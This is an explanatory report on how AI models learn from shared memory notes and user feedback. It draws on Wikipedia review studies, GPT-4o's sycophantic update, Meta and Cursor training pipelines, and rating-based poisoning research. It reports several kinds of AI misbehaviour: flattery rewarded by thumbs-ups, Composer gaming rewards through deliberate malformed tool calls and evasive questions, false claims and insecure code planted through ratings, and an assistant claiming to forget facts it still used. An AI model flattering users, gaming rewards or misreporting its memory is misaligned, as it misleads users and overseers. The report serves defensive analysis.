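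The number of bad edits that became visible fell by 1.78 standard deviations for people without accounts and by 1.27 overall. Large drops were almost guaranteed, since an edit that a reviewer rejects in the queue never becomes visible. The side effects are more informative, and they were small. There was some evidence that people without accounts edited less, but the share of newcomers who came back fell only slightly. Before the change, 67% of registered newcomers whose first work had not been published returned, and the model's estimate for afterwards was about 2% lower. Critics had feared that people would stop contributing if their work didn't appear at once. Average quality didn't clearly change either, though supporters had hoped that review would teach people to write better edits.

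The study had no comparison group of editions that didn't adopt the system, so other events at the same time could have affected the results. Its tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and could therefore have missed a moderate loss of contributors.

Review delays also vary so much that an average may not match what any editor experiences. The German edition had 19,994 people who could review edits, and half of all edits from people without accounts waited two hours or less. The Russian edition had 2,422 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. If Ana moved this week's release to Friday, a two-hour wait for review would be a nuisance, but a 13-day wait would last until after the release. A company that holds shared notes for review therefore needs an available reviewer and a way for people with authority to skip the queue. FlaggedRevs doesn't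 tell editors whether a reviewer has accepted their work, but an assistant easily could.

### Making people register

Wikipedia has always let people edit without an account. The Signpost (2021), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia editors, explained that the site published these editors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify their internet connections, next to their edits. Since November 2025, the English edition has instead given them temporary accounts, which require no registration and hide the address from most people.

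The argument for requiring accounts is that unregistered editors do most of the vandalism, as much as 97% of it by one estimate. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) tested the effect of a requirement on 136 sites on Wikia, which hosts collaborative sites about subjects such as games and television shows. Each site had abruptly stopped allowing unregistered editing. Hill and Shaw compared activity in the eight weeks before and after the change, allowing for each site's existing trend.

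| Per week on a typical site | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that somebody later reverted | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody reverted | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| New accounts that made an edit | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The requirement removed most of the bad edits, 34 in all, along with 208 others, or about six for each bad edit avoided. Some of the 208 may have been bad edits that nobody noticed, but the number of words that lasted through later versions fell by 44%, so the sites lost useful work too.

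People who already had accounts also contributed less, although the new rule only required them to log in. Their unreverted edits fell by roughly a third. Hill and Shaw suggest that unregistered editors' contributions, even poor ones, prompt regulars to improve a page.

The sites' administrators generally asked for the requirement, and they may have done so at an unusual moment. The study had no control group, and Hill and Shaw don't claim that sites that never made the change would respond the same way. Unreverted edits fell on 86 sites but rose on 50. The increase in new accounts is the least certain result, since it is statistically indistinguishable from zero without the largest sites.

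Ben already has an account, so the comparable barrier for an assistant is some other effort, such as filling in a form and giving a reason before he can report an outdated build command. He may not bother, and the requirement wouldn't be worthwhile if each wrong build command wastes only a minute of somebody's time. Hill and Shaw note that barriers could be worthwhile if each bad edit did enormous damage, and a wrong refund period might. That is another reason to question people only about corrections that could do expensive damage.

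### Newcomers who meant well

Wikipedia's defenses against vandals also affected people who were trying to help. The number of active editors on the English edition grew to 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall. Halfaker and colleagues asked whether later newcomers were worse or whether Wikipedia was treating them worse. They assessed newcomers' first editing sessions to identify those contributing in good faith. They counted a newcomer as having stayed if she edited again between two and six months later.

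The share of newcomers acting in good faith had held steady in recent years, but fewer and fewer of them stayed. Editors were rejecting more of their early work, and newcomers whose work was rejected were less likely to stay. The effect was stronger when the editor used a semi-automated tool. Some of these tools let an editor undo a change and send a prewritten warning with one click. By mid-2008, three quarters of new users received their first message from a semi-automated tool or a fully automatic program.

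The researchers conclude that rejection helped cause the decline. Their evidence is observational, though, and newcomers who made clumsy edits in good faith may have been more likely both to have them rejected and to give up anyway. Tran and colleagues, by contrast, found that holding newcomers' work for review hardly affected whether they returned. The two findings are compatible if waiting discourages people less than a public rejection and a form letter.

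This matters for Ben, who may be wrong about the release day in his first week. If the assistant answers his correction with "This conflicts with existing information and has not been saved", he may not offer another in his second week, even if he is right about the payment provider. The assistant could instead tell him that Ana set the release for Thursday, link to her message, and ask where he saw Tuesday.

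### What automatic flags change

Wikipedia reviewers can't check every edit, so they rely on clues, and one of the easiest to use is whether the editor has an account. This clue helps them catch vandals, but it also exposes harmless unregistered editors to extra suspicion while established editors escape notice. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) studied whether flagging edits by algorithm changes this.

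In 23 editions, editors could switch on colored flags next to recent changes. A model gave each edit a score for how likely it was to be damaging, and the flag appeared when the score passed a threshold. Edits just below and just above a threshold should be almost equally good, so any sudden jump in reverts there is probably an effect of the flag. At the lowest threshold, "maybe damaging", reverts within 48 hours changed as follows:

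| Who made the edit | Just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered editor | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Registered editor | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Registered editor without a profile page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Registered editor with a profile page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

When edits weren't flagged, those by unregistered editors were about three times as likely to be reverted as those by registered editors with similar scores. The gap was much smaller for flagged edits, and at the next threshold, "likely damaging", it nearly closed, at 50.2% against 44.5%. The flags narrowed the gap by increasing reverts of registered editors' work, not by reducing reverts of unregistered editors' work.

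The last two rows show the opposite pattern. The flags widened the gap between registered editors who had a profile page, which is a sign that someone has settled in, and those who didn't. At the highest threshold, the flags also had a slightly larger effect on unregistered editors, but some editions ran programs that automatically reverted edits at that threshold, which makes this result harder to interpret.

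Reverts tripled for edits of similar quality, so TeBlunthuis and colleagues checked whether the extra ones were mistakes by looking for reverts that a third editor then undid. For unregistered editors, these fell slightly, from 3.08% of reverts to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" threshold. That is somewhat reassuring, but this measure misses bad reverts that nobody noticed. The design also isolates only the effect of the flag. Other differences between registered and unregistered editors may explain why its effect differed between the two groups, and the model was biased against unregistered editors.

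Such flags could help an assistant draw attention to senior people's mistakes. A reviewer will probably accept the claim that the payment provider blocks changes on Wednesdays if Ana's name is on it. A flag reading "no source, and contradicted by the provider's website" gives the reviewer a reason to check. The flag should state the reason, because a colored dot alone would mostly just make the reviewer suspicious.

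### What an assistant's memory lacks

Open editing works on Wikipedia because so many people can see what has changed. Claude Tag also lets anyone in a channel change its notes, but an assistant's memory usually hides changes. Someone who asks about the release day sees an answer, and perhaps a link, but doesn't see the note's earlier versions or know that it changed yesterday.

Even fewer people watch a personal memory store, since it would be wrong to let colleagues review it. If a user's notes say that antibiotics cure colds, no other editor will ask for a source. The assistant has to check the claim itself, or show the user the note and the evidence against it.

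Wikipedia also has many people who enjoy this work. In Priedhorsky and colleagues' data, the most active 0.1% of editors, about 4,200 people, wrote some 44% of the words that readers saw. In a company of 40, 0.1% is less than one person. But a small company also has less to check. Priedhorsky and colleagues assumed that checking an edit takes 30 seconds, so checking Wikipedia's 280,000 daily edits would take 28,000 people working five minutes a day. At that rate, if the company's assistant saves 20 shared notes a day, one person can check them all in ten minutes.

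She can only do so if the software gives her a list of changes, with the old text, the new text, who prompted each change and a link to the conversation. If the assistant overwrites a note, she has nothing to compare. She also needs somewhere to record an objection. Otherwise she and Ben could keep replacing each other's notes without knowing that they disagree. A combined entry that holds both claims and their sources serves some of the purposes of a talk page, if people can add to it.

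An encyclopedia article also has no effect until someone reads it, while an assistant can act on a note by itself. If a wrong note leads it to email customers on Monday night to announce a Tuesday release, correcting the note on Tuesday morning won't recall the emails, and neither will restoring the whole memory to an earlier state. To prevent any wrong action, a revert has to come before the assistant first acts on the note, which could be a few seconds after saving it.

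For most shared notes in a small company, the assistant can reasonably save corrections immediately if someone reviews the day's changes and the assistant checks again before acting on a new one. The release day could instead have a watchlist with only Ana on it. If Ben said it was Tuesday, the assistant would send her his message and keep answering "Thursday" until she replied. If she were on holiday, the message should go to whoever is covering for her, or Ben's correction could wait as long as an edit on the Russian Wikipedia.

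## Feedback that is trained into the model

If Ben's "Releases go out on Tuesday" is a note in the shared store, Ana can find and change it, but she has no note to edit if the assistant's developer trains the model on Ben's conversation instead. Some developers now repeatedly update a deployed model's weights with data from its use, which is called continual fine-tuning. One group's ratings and replies can then change the answers everyone gets, including people who have switched memory off.

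### How a reaction becomes a reward

A developer has to turn a person's reaction into a number before a model can learn from it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This score, called the reward, usually combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the signals used to train ChatGPT.

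No user is there to rate the answers that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to predict what people would think of them. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe two kinds that Meta built for the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One kind learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives the two answers scores *r*₁ and *r*₂ and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first:

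probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

One kind of reward model scores responses to predict which of two a person will choose. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. A simpler kind predicts whether the user will react in a particular way, for instance with a thumbs-up.

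Edits and replies can also become rewards. A coding assistant can check whether the programmer kept its changes. In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a judge model reads the user's next message and votes several times on whether the last answer was good, bad or neither. "That worked" counts in the answer's favor, and asking the same thing again counts against it. A reply such as "you should have checked the file first" also describes what to change, so the judge turns it into a short hint. Training then moves the model towards the words it would have chosen if given the hint beforehand.

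The quality of feedback is limited by the tool that collects it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026) evaluated current feedback tools in a study with eBay and found that common faults include being hard to discover and using unclear terms. People who find the feedback buttons may also differ from those who don't.

### What a weight update leaves out

Suppose Ana gives a thumbs-down to a draft schedule with a Wednesday release, and the developer trains on her rating. Afterwards, the developer can see that many weights have changed slightly, but can't find her objection to Wednesday in any of them.

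An update made through training can't be clearly traced to one person. Training combines Ana's rating with everyone else's, so a later answer about schedules may reflect ratings from thousands of people. The developer can keep a log of who rated what, but the log doesn't show which ratings caused a particular answer. It can also be hard to tell which part of the assistant's work a reward was for. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, points out that a reward may cover a whole run, and a single run can now span hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words).

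The update can also change behavior that the feedback wasn't about. A note about releases can be limited to one product, but Ana's thumbs-down might make the model slower to suggest Wednesdays, or less willing to draft schedules at all. After tuning for social chat, one version of the model behind Meta's characters scored 50.5% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the model it came from. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so that it couldn't favor them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

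### From Tay to trust scores

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on a Wednesday in March 2016, and by Friday the company's head of research was apologizing for the chatbot's tweets (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Some users had tried to teach Tay to behave badly, so the obvious remedy was to identify and ignore them.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested this remedy at Meta. They trained a model to recognize unsafe messages from 200 examples labeled by about 20 simulated users. The model misclassified 4% of new messages when all the users labeled honestly, and 31% when half of them were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

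The best defense compared each user's labels with the predictions of a model trained on other examples. It ignored users who disagreed with the predictions too often, then dropped any remaining labels that looked wrong. This cut the error rate to 12%, compared with 19% when each label was judged without regard to its author. But the defense backfired against trolls who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all as safe, raising the error rate from 21% to 28%. Ju and colleagues didn't test what happens when a model learns from its users, goes back into service and learns again.

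### When honest ratings go wrong

The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI began releasing on April 24, 2025. Removing trolls wouldn't have prevented it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

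The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings can favor agreeable answers even when everyone rates sincerely. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.82 to 0.66. If accuracy has only 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.66.

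It is unclear how much of the damage the ratings caused. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, as saved notes did in PASB, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. That result was weaker evidence than it appeared, because the test counted thumbs-ups among other things, and training had just rewarded the model for getting them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and now calls that the wrong decision.

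By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the model's metrics look good. In its first statement, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help when people come to regret following flattering advice, though some may stay satisfied with the advice for a long time.

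#### What a thumbs-up predictor learns

Meta considered using predicted thumbs-ups as a reward for its characters, but Nie and colleagues concluded from a small study that these predictions were unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning. The predictions had looked promising because they agreed well with those of the model trained on people's choices between answers.

One reason was the timing of the ratings. Users often ignored a clarifying question and then gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictor favored wordy answers over useful questions. Users also tended to rate at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so flattery scored well. The share of positive ratings varied widely between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor could predict ratings well from the activity alone. It also gave too much weight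 to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier.

Meta kept the thumbs-up predictor for the more limited job of helping to choose the best of several finished answers to use as training examples. A flawed score does less harm there because it is only used to choose among answers the model has already written. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model to raise the score, so it is more likely to produce answers the predictor overrates.

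Meta's twelfth version shows that reward models trained on people's choices have this weakness too. On users' conversations, the reward model preferred the new version to the old one 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On internal conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. When real users tried the twelfth version, how many of them engaged barely changed, and how much they engaged fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a figure above 65% as a warning, which is a sensible reading of a score that looks too good. (More chatting is also a questionable goal. A good office assistant might get people off the chat sooner.)

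### What one determined user can do

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that users can plant a false claim in a model through ratings, even though they can't write its answers. An attacker words requests so that the model sometimes states the claim, then gives those answers a thumbs-up. If the developer trains on the ratings, the model may repeat the claim to people who ask ordinary questions.

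The researchers first measured the effect of training when an attacker could insert false answers directly into the training data. Of 2,000 training examples, 10% contained the attack. The trained model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and stated it in 93% of its open-ended answers. These figures are an upper limit, and no ordinary user has direct access to the training data.

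With only prompts and ratings, the results were weaker and depended on the kind of claim:

| What the attacker tried to teach | False or insecure option chosen, out of two | In open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal exists | 5% before; 51% or 65% after, depending on the prompts | No lasting effect at ordinary volumes |
| False financial news | 34% before; 81% after | No lasting effect at ordinary volumes |
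| An insecure way of writing code | 53% after | 60% |

Guessing between two options would produce the invented animal 50% of the time, so a model that chooses it 51% of the time no longer favors the true answer but has barely learned to favor the false one. When asked open-ended questions about the animal or the news, the model reverted to its earlier answers, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 examples came from the attack. The false claim reached 16% of answers only in a preliminary run where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples came from the attack.

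The code result is more worrying. After about 200 attack examples, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended tasks, switching off a check that a website is genuine. At one example a minute, a person could produce that many in under four hours. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new "fact".

#### Why more ratings don't dilute the attack

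In the financial news experiment, 100 attack examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time. The same proportion of fake ratings would hardly change a film's average. The researchers attribute this to the attack examples all pushing the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

The relevant number is therefore how many other people have given feedback on the same subject. An assistant with millions of ratings could still have only a few about the company's refund period.

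The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers assembled data to imitate an attacker's ratings instead of attacking a commercial product, and companies may filter such ratings out. The main results also came from a training method that uses single ratings. Hillel and colleagues call the effect comparable under a second method, which compares pairs of answers, but their figures are only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers. The study shows that this kind of attack is possible, but it did not test how well the attack would work against a large, defended assistant.

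### Thanked for failing

An assistant that learns continually also has to judge which of its attempts were good enough to repeat. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this with small Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day, and each night it trained a small adapter on the attempts a judge had accepted. The study ran 127 of these simulations, each covering up to a year.

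Most of them took place in a simulated online shop, where the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored about 13 out of 100 before it learned anything. The first experiment compared different judges, with four or five lives for each:

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own judgment | 27 |
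| The model's own judgment, with the user's comments | 23 |
| No training | 14 |

The models that judged themselves reached scores of 45 to 55 by the end of the first week, then lost most of their gains. After a year, five lives that combined self-judgment with users' comments had an average score of 5, while one that learned from true outcomes scored 61. The comparison is imperfect because the model could also retry failed tasks in every setup except the one that used true outcomes.

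#### Polite goodbyes

In later experiments, the simulated shoppers behaved more like people, and a separate model scored their reactions. In one experiment, a shopper wanted men's loafers for under $60. The assistant bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying. The scoring model gave this reaction the top score, so the failed attempt became a lesson. In three of the experiment's five lives, the assistant learned one to three such lessons on the first night. Its scores in those lives fell to 3 or less the next day and never recovered.

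A stricter reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8% with the earlier reader. With this stricter reader, four of five lives scored 53 to 60 on day 14. But clear verdicts were rare, so these models got only about two lessons a day. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, and Kongsilp doesn't know why.

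Across 97 of the 14-day lives in the shop, a larger share of failed attempts among the lessons predicted a lower final score. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was −0.81, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. This result is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures to learn from.

The first night gives better evidence because every life starts at about the same level. Of the 20 lives in the shop that used a reading model, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or less. Of the other thirteen, twelve ended at 28 or more, and one never learned anything.

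#### Customers who couldn't see the result

Unlike the shoppers, who knew what the assistant had bought, customers in a customer-service simulation saw the conversation but not the database where the assistant changed their bookings and orders. They often thanked it sincerely after it had used the wrong payment method or missed a detail. The stricter reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the accepted lessons were still failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4%.

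At the company of 40, a customer might thank the assistant for telling her she can get a refund within 90 days. Her thanks would be sincere, but the assistant would learn the wrong policy from them unless the company does allow 90 days. Interpreting her message more accurately couldn't fix this, because she doesn't know the policy either.

Learning from true outcomes wasn't safe in this simulation either. The larger model's overall success rate fell from 23% to 13%, although every lesson came from a real success. Nearly three quarters of those lessons were about airlines, where the model succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telephone problems, which it never practiced, fell from 32% to 10%. Models that learned from customers' reactions scored 4% overall, compared with 13% for those that learned from true outcomes, but with three lives per group,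 that gap could be chance. The gap on airline problems was clearer, at 2% compared with 35%.

All the users were simulated, and the models in the shop learned little except how to complete a purchase. Larger models may judge their own work better and may not collapse after one bad lesson. But they would have the same trouble with customers who can't tell whether the model has succeeded.

### A new model every five hours

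Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on what programmers do with its suggestions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse.

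Speed has a technical benefit because the model learns from reactions to its own recent behavior instead of an older version's. Meta similarly found that training on conversations with the latest version of its characters increased user engagement by 10.6%, compared with training on conversations with earlier versions. But five hours leaves people little time to develop the kind of unease that OpenAI's testers felt about GPT-4o, so Cursor depends heavily on automatic tests.

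In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, programmers kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains on useful measures, though Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error. Programmers may also keep an edit without checking it, and the insecure code in the poisoning study would have worked normally until somebody exploited it.

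#### Gaming the reward

Composer learned two ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, it must send a correctly formed request to a tool. Cursor originally discarded examples with malformed requests, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by sending one when it was likely to fail the task. Cursor fixed this by counting malformed requests as failures.

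In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and the model received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs-up predictor had the opposite fault of undervaluing clarifying questions, and neither reward measured whether a question was worth asking.

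Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time getting away with cheating with real users than in a simulation, because people with work to finish complain when the model fails them. Each attempt at cheating then serves as a bug report. This holds for broken edits, which programmers notice, but much less for flattery or a refund answer that pleases the customer, because the people who could report the problem are giving the response a thumbs-up.

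### Training a model for one user

Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. *OpenClaw-RL* can train a model for a single user while she works with it. The model runs on a server that receives her replies, scores the previous answers and updates the weights in the background.

Wang and colleagues tested this with three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them stated these preferences in the first message of a session. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the model's first answer suited the user three sessions in a row. They compared training with Mem0 and Cognee, two memory systems that don't change the model's weights.

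| Method | One model for each user | One model for all three |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenClaw-RL* training | 15.0 sessions | 10.3 sessions |
| Mem0 notes | 15.1 sessions | 14.5 sessions |
| Cognee notes | 15.1 sessions | 14.9 sessions |

For a single user, training was no faster than keeping notes. Training saves the space that notes take up in the model's input, but the user can no longer read what the assistant has learned about her. If both options are available, notes seem the better choice for preferences that fit in a sentence.

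Sharing one model made training about a third faster, but this gives only limited support for pooling everyone's feedback. The three users' preferences hardly conflicted, because whose preferences applied could be inferred from the task, which was homework, grading or writing comments. The experiment didn't cover users who want different things from the same task, such as Chloe wanting short reports and Ana wanting long ones. It also used a 4-billion-parameter model and simple measures of success, such as whether the grading reached 100 tokens.

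### Comparing the defenses

These failures have different causes, and each of the main defenses covers only some of them.

| Defense | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on each person's ratings | One person with a lot of time | Many accounts, and sincere ratings that favor flattery |
| Trust scores | People who often rate wrongly | Attackers whose ratings look plausible |
| Verified outcomes | Thanks for failed work | Results nobody can check, and lessons on too few kinds of task |
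| Held-out tests | Any change that somebody thought to test for | Other changes |
| Separate adapters | The number of people a bad lesson reaches | Harm to the person whose adapter it is |

#### Caps and trust scores

A cap should limit the number of ratings each person can contribute, because a cap on their share would allow more ratings as the data grows. Meta lets no single character supply more than 3% of the conversations it selects for training. A similar limit for users would allow one person 300 ratings out of 10,000, three times the 100 needed for the false headline. If each person could contribute only five ratings on a subject, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply 100. At the company of 40, that would take half the staff, but on a service with free sign-up, one person could create the accounts in a few minutes.

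Trust scores work better against people who are usually careless or hostile. But the method that Ju and colleagues tested measures trust by agreement with a model that learned from the same crowd, so it has the same weakness as Dawid and Skene's method when most users have read the same outdated wiki. The influence limits developed for recommender systems avoid this, but only where later events show who was right.

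#### Verified outcomes

When the developer can check the result of a conversation, that result is a better training signal than the user's thanks. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) train a shopping assistant on conversations that ended in a purchase. The assistant ranks products, and its reward depends on where it ranked the one the customer bought. The reward is 1 for first place and 0.5 for third. A second training stage uses what customers said during the conversation, because a purchase doesn't show why they rejected the earlier suggestions.

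Faking a purchase costs money, and customers don't buy things to be polite. But a purchase shows only that the customer bought the product, and she might return it a week later. Kongsilp suggests using later events such as returns and cancellations as further evidence, which seems worth waiting for. Developers should also balance the lessons across different kinds of task, given what happened to the model that learned mostly about airlines.

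#### Tests before release

A general test of ability is unlikely to detect a planted claim. In the poisoning experiments, scores on a broad knowledge test stayed about the same while the model learned to prefer falsehoods. OpenAI's tests also showed good results before it released the version of GPT-4o that flattered users. The developer needs tests aimed at what feedback is likely to distort. For example, the developer could have a simulated user insist that antibiotics cure colds, and check that the new version disagrees as often as the old one did.

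These tests work only if the developer keeps them out of training and doesn't judge the model by the same signal that trained it. Meta's comparison of users' conversations with internal ones is useful because a model that improves on one and gets worse on the other has probably learned to exploit the score. People should also try the model themselves. OpenAI's testers noticed a problem that didn't show up in its measurements, and the company would have done better to wait a few days and find out what it was.

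#### Separate adapters

If each user has a separate adapter, a mistake learned from one user doesn't affect the others. If Ben's adapter learns Tuesday, Ana's answers don't change. But a personal adapter learns from very little data, so each mistake has more effect, and in Kongsilp's study a single failed attempt on the first night could ruin an adapter. An adapter that learns to agree with a user about antibiotics would be at least as bad as a saved note, and harder to detect.

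Adapters are best suited to style and habits that are hard to put into words, such as how a particular programmer likes to organize code. The company's release day should not be trained into any weights, because it fits in one sentence, may change next month, and would be much harder to remove from weights than to edit in a line of text.

Before training feedback into the weights that all users share, the developer could use Don-Yehiya and colleagues' check to find comments that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question, then look for independent evidence that those comments are true. Much of the remaining feedback should apply only to the person who gave it.

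## Undoing a correction that should not have been saved

Suppose the company gives refunds for 30 days, and a note in the assistant's shared memory store said so. Then a customer's email mentioned 90 days, somebody asked the assistant to remember it, and the new note replaced the old one. Over the next two weeks, the assistant put the 90-day figure in a weekly summary and used that summary to write a guide for new staff. It also promised five customers a 90-day refund and paid one of them on day 60. When Ana notices and tells the assistant to undo this, she could mean any of four things.

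### Four meanings of "undo"

Deleting the note about 90 days leaves the assistant with no note of the refund period, so it may guess one or find the 90 days again in the staff guide. Restoring the earlier value brings back the 30 days, if the software kept the old note. Removing what the assistant derived from the note means correcting the summary and the guide. Repairing actions means writing to the five customers and deciding what to do about the refund. The company may well choose to keep its promise, but people should make that decision rather than the memory system.

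| What Ana asks for | What the assistant needs | What is still wrong if it stops there |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the note | The note's location | It has no refund period on file, and the guide still contains 90 days |
| Restore the earlier value | The old version | The guide contradicts the note |
| Remove what came from the note | A record of what it used to write each text | Five customers expect 90 days |
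| Repair the actions | A log of messages and payments | The company can't recall the emails and may not recover the money |

An editor's revert on Wikipedia deletes the bad text and restores the old text in one step, but it doesn't correct copies elsewhere.

### How much evidence a reversible note needs

The easier a note is to undo, the less evidence the assistant needs before saving it. Let *p* be the probability that a correction is true. If it is true, people use the note *T* times and each use brings a benefit *b*. If it is false, people use it *D* times before somebody detects the error, each use does harm *c*, and undoing it costs *K*. Counting the value of not saving as zero, the assistant should save the correction when the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss:

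*p* × *bT* > (1 − *p*) × (*cD* + *K*)

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > (*cD* + *K*) / (*bT* + *cD* + *K*)

Suppose a true note would help 100 times (*T* = 100), each time doing one unit of good (*b* = 1), while each use of a false note does five units of harm (*c* = 5).

| Uses before detection (*D*) | Cost of undoing (*K*) | Save if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 33% |
| 10 | 50 | 50% |
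| 100 | 0 | 83% |

It can make sense to save a claim that is probably false if people catch mistakes quickly and can undo them with no effort. Saving the same claim requires strong evidence if mistakes last ten times as long.

The formula applies only to corrections that have passed the check on authority.

Passing the threshold also shows only that saving a correction is better than ignoring it. In the last row of the table, a correction that is 90% likely to be true passes easily, but the 10% chance of 500 units of harm is still an expected loss of 50 units. It is worth asking a question first if the loss from asking is less than 50 units.

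#### When reach changes the threshold

Suppose 40 people share the note. If the benefit, the harm and the work of undoing it all grow 40-fold, the factor of 40 cancels out and the threshold stays the same, so wide reach alone is not a reason to demand a higher *p*. It is a reason to ask first, because the expected loss is 40 times larger and asking takes no more effort than before.

In practice, the terms often grow unequally. These thresholds start from the 33% case:

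| What happens when 40 people share the note | Save if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| Every term grows 40-fold | 33% |
| A true note helps only the ten people who didn't already know, but a false one misleads all 40 | 67% |
| Everyone assumes a colleague has checked it, so each person uses it 100 times before anyone objects | 83% |
| Somebody reports the error after ten uses in total, not ten each | 1% |

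The last row is the hope behind open editing, but few of the 40 would recognize a wrong refund period.

### Keeping the old version

Overwriting a note keeps the memory store small, but the assistant can't restore the earlier value if it no longer has it. Keeping old versions solves this, but the assistant may then retrieve an outdated value and use it.

Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, measured this risk with chats and emails written for fictional users whose circumstances change. When each note described its own history in a sentence, the assistant answered 79 of 81 questions correctly. When the software stored old and new values as separate versions, the assistant answered 72 correctly, because outdated values turned up beside the current ones. The gap is only seven questions, and both designs kept the history, but the result suggests that an old value should either sit in the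 same sentence as its replacement or stay out of ordinary searches. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Kumiho that takes the second approach. It never alters a saved revision, marks which one is active, and retrieves the others only when somebody asks for them.

Which is better probably depends on why the value changed. If the old value was once right, such as an earlier release day, it can be useful to mention it in the same sentence as its replacement. But the 90-day figure was never right, and showing it to the model again, even labeled as a mistake, could lead the model to use it. That version therefore belongs in a history that people can open but the assistant doesn't normally read.

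### What deletion leaves behind

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows three commercial assistants having trouble with even the first meaning of "undo". After a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, it used the fact in the next exchange. Microsoft's Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and told the user it wouldn't retain it, but referred to it again because it was still in the chat history. In Gemini, a user could delete individual messages that mentioned Paris, but the assistant's later replies still revealed where she lived. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

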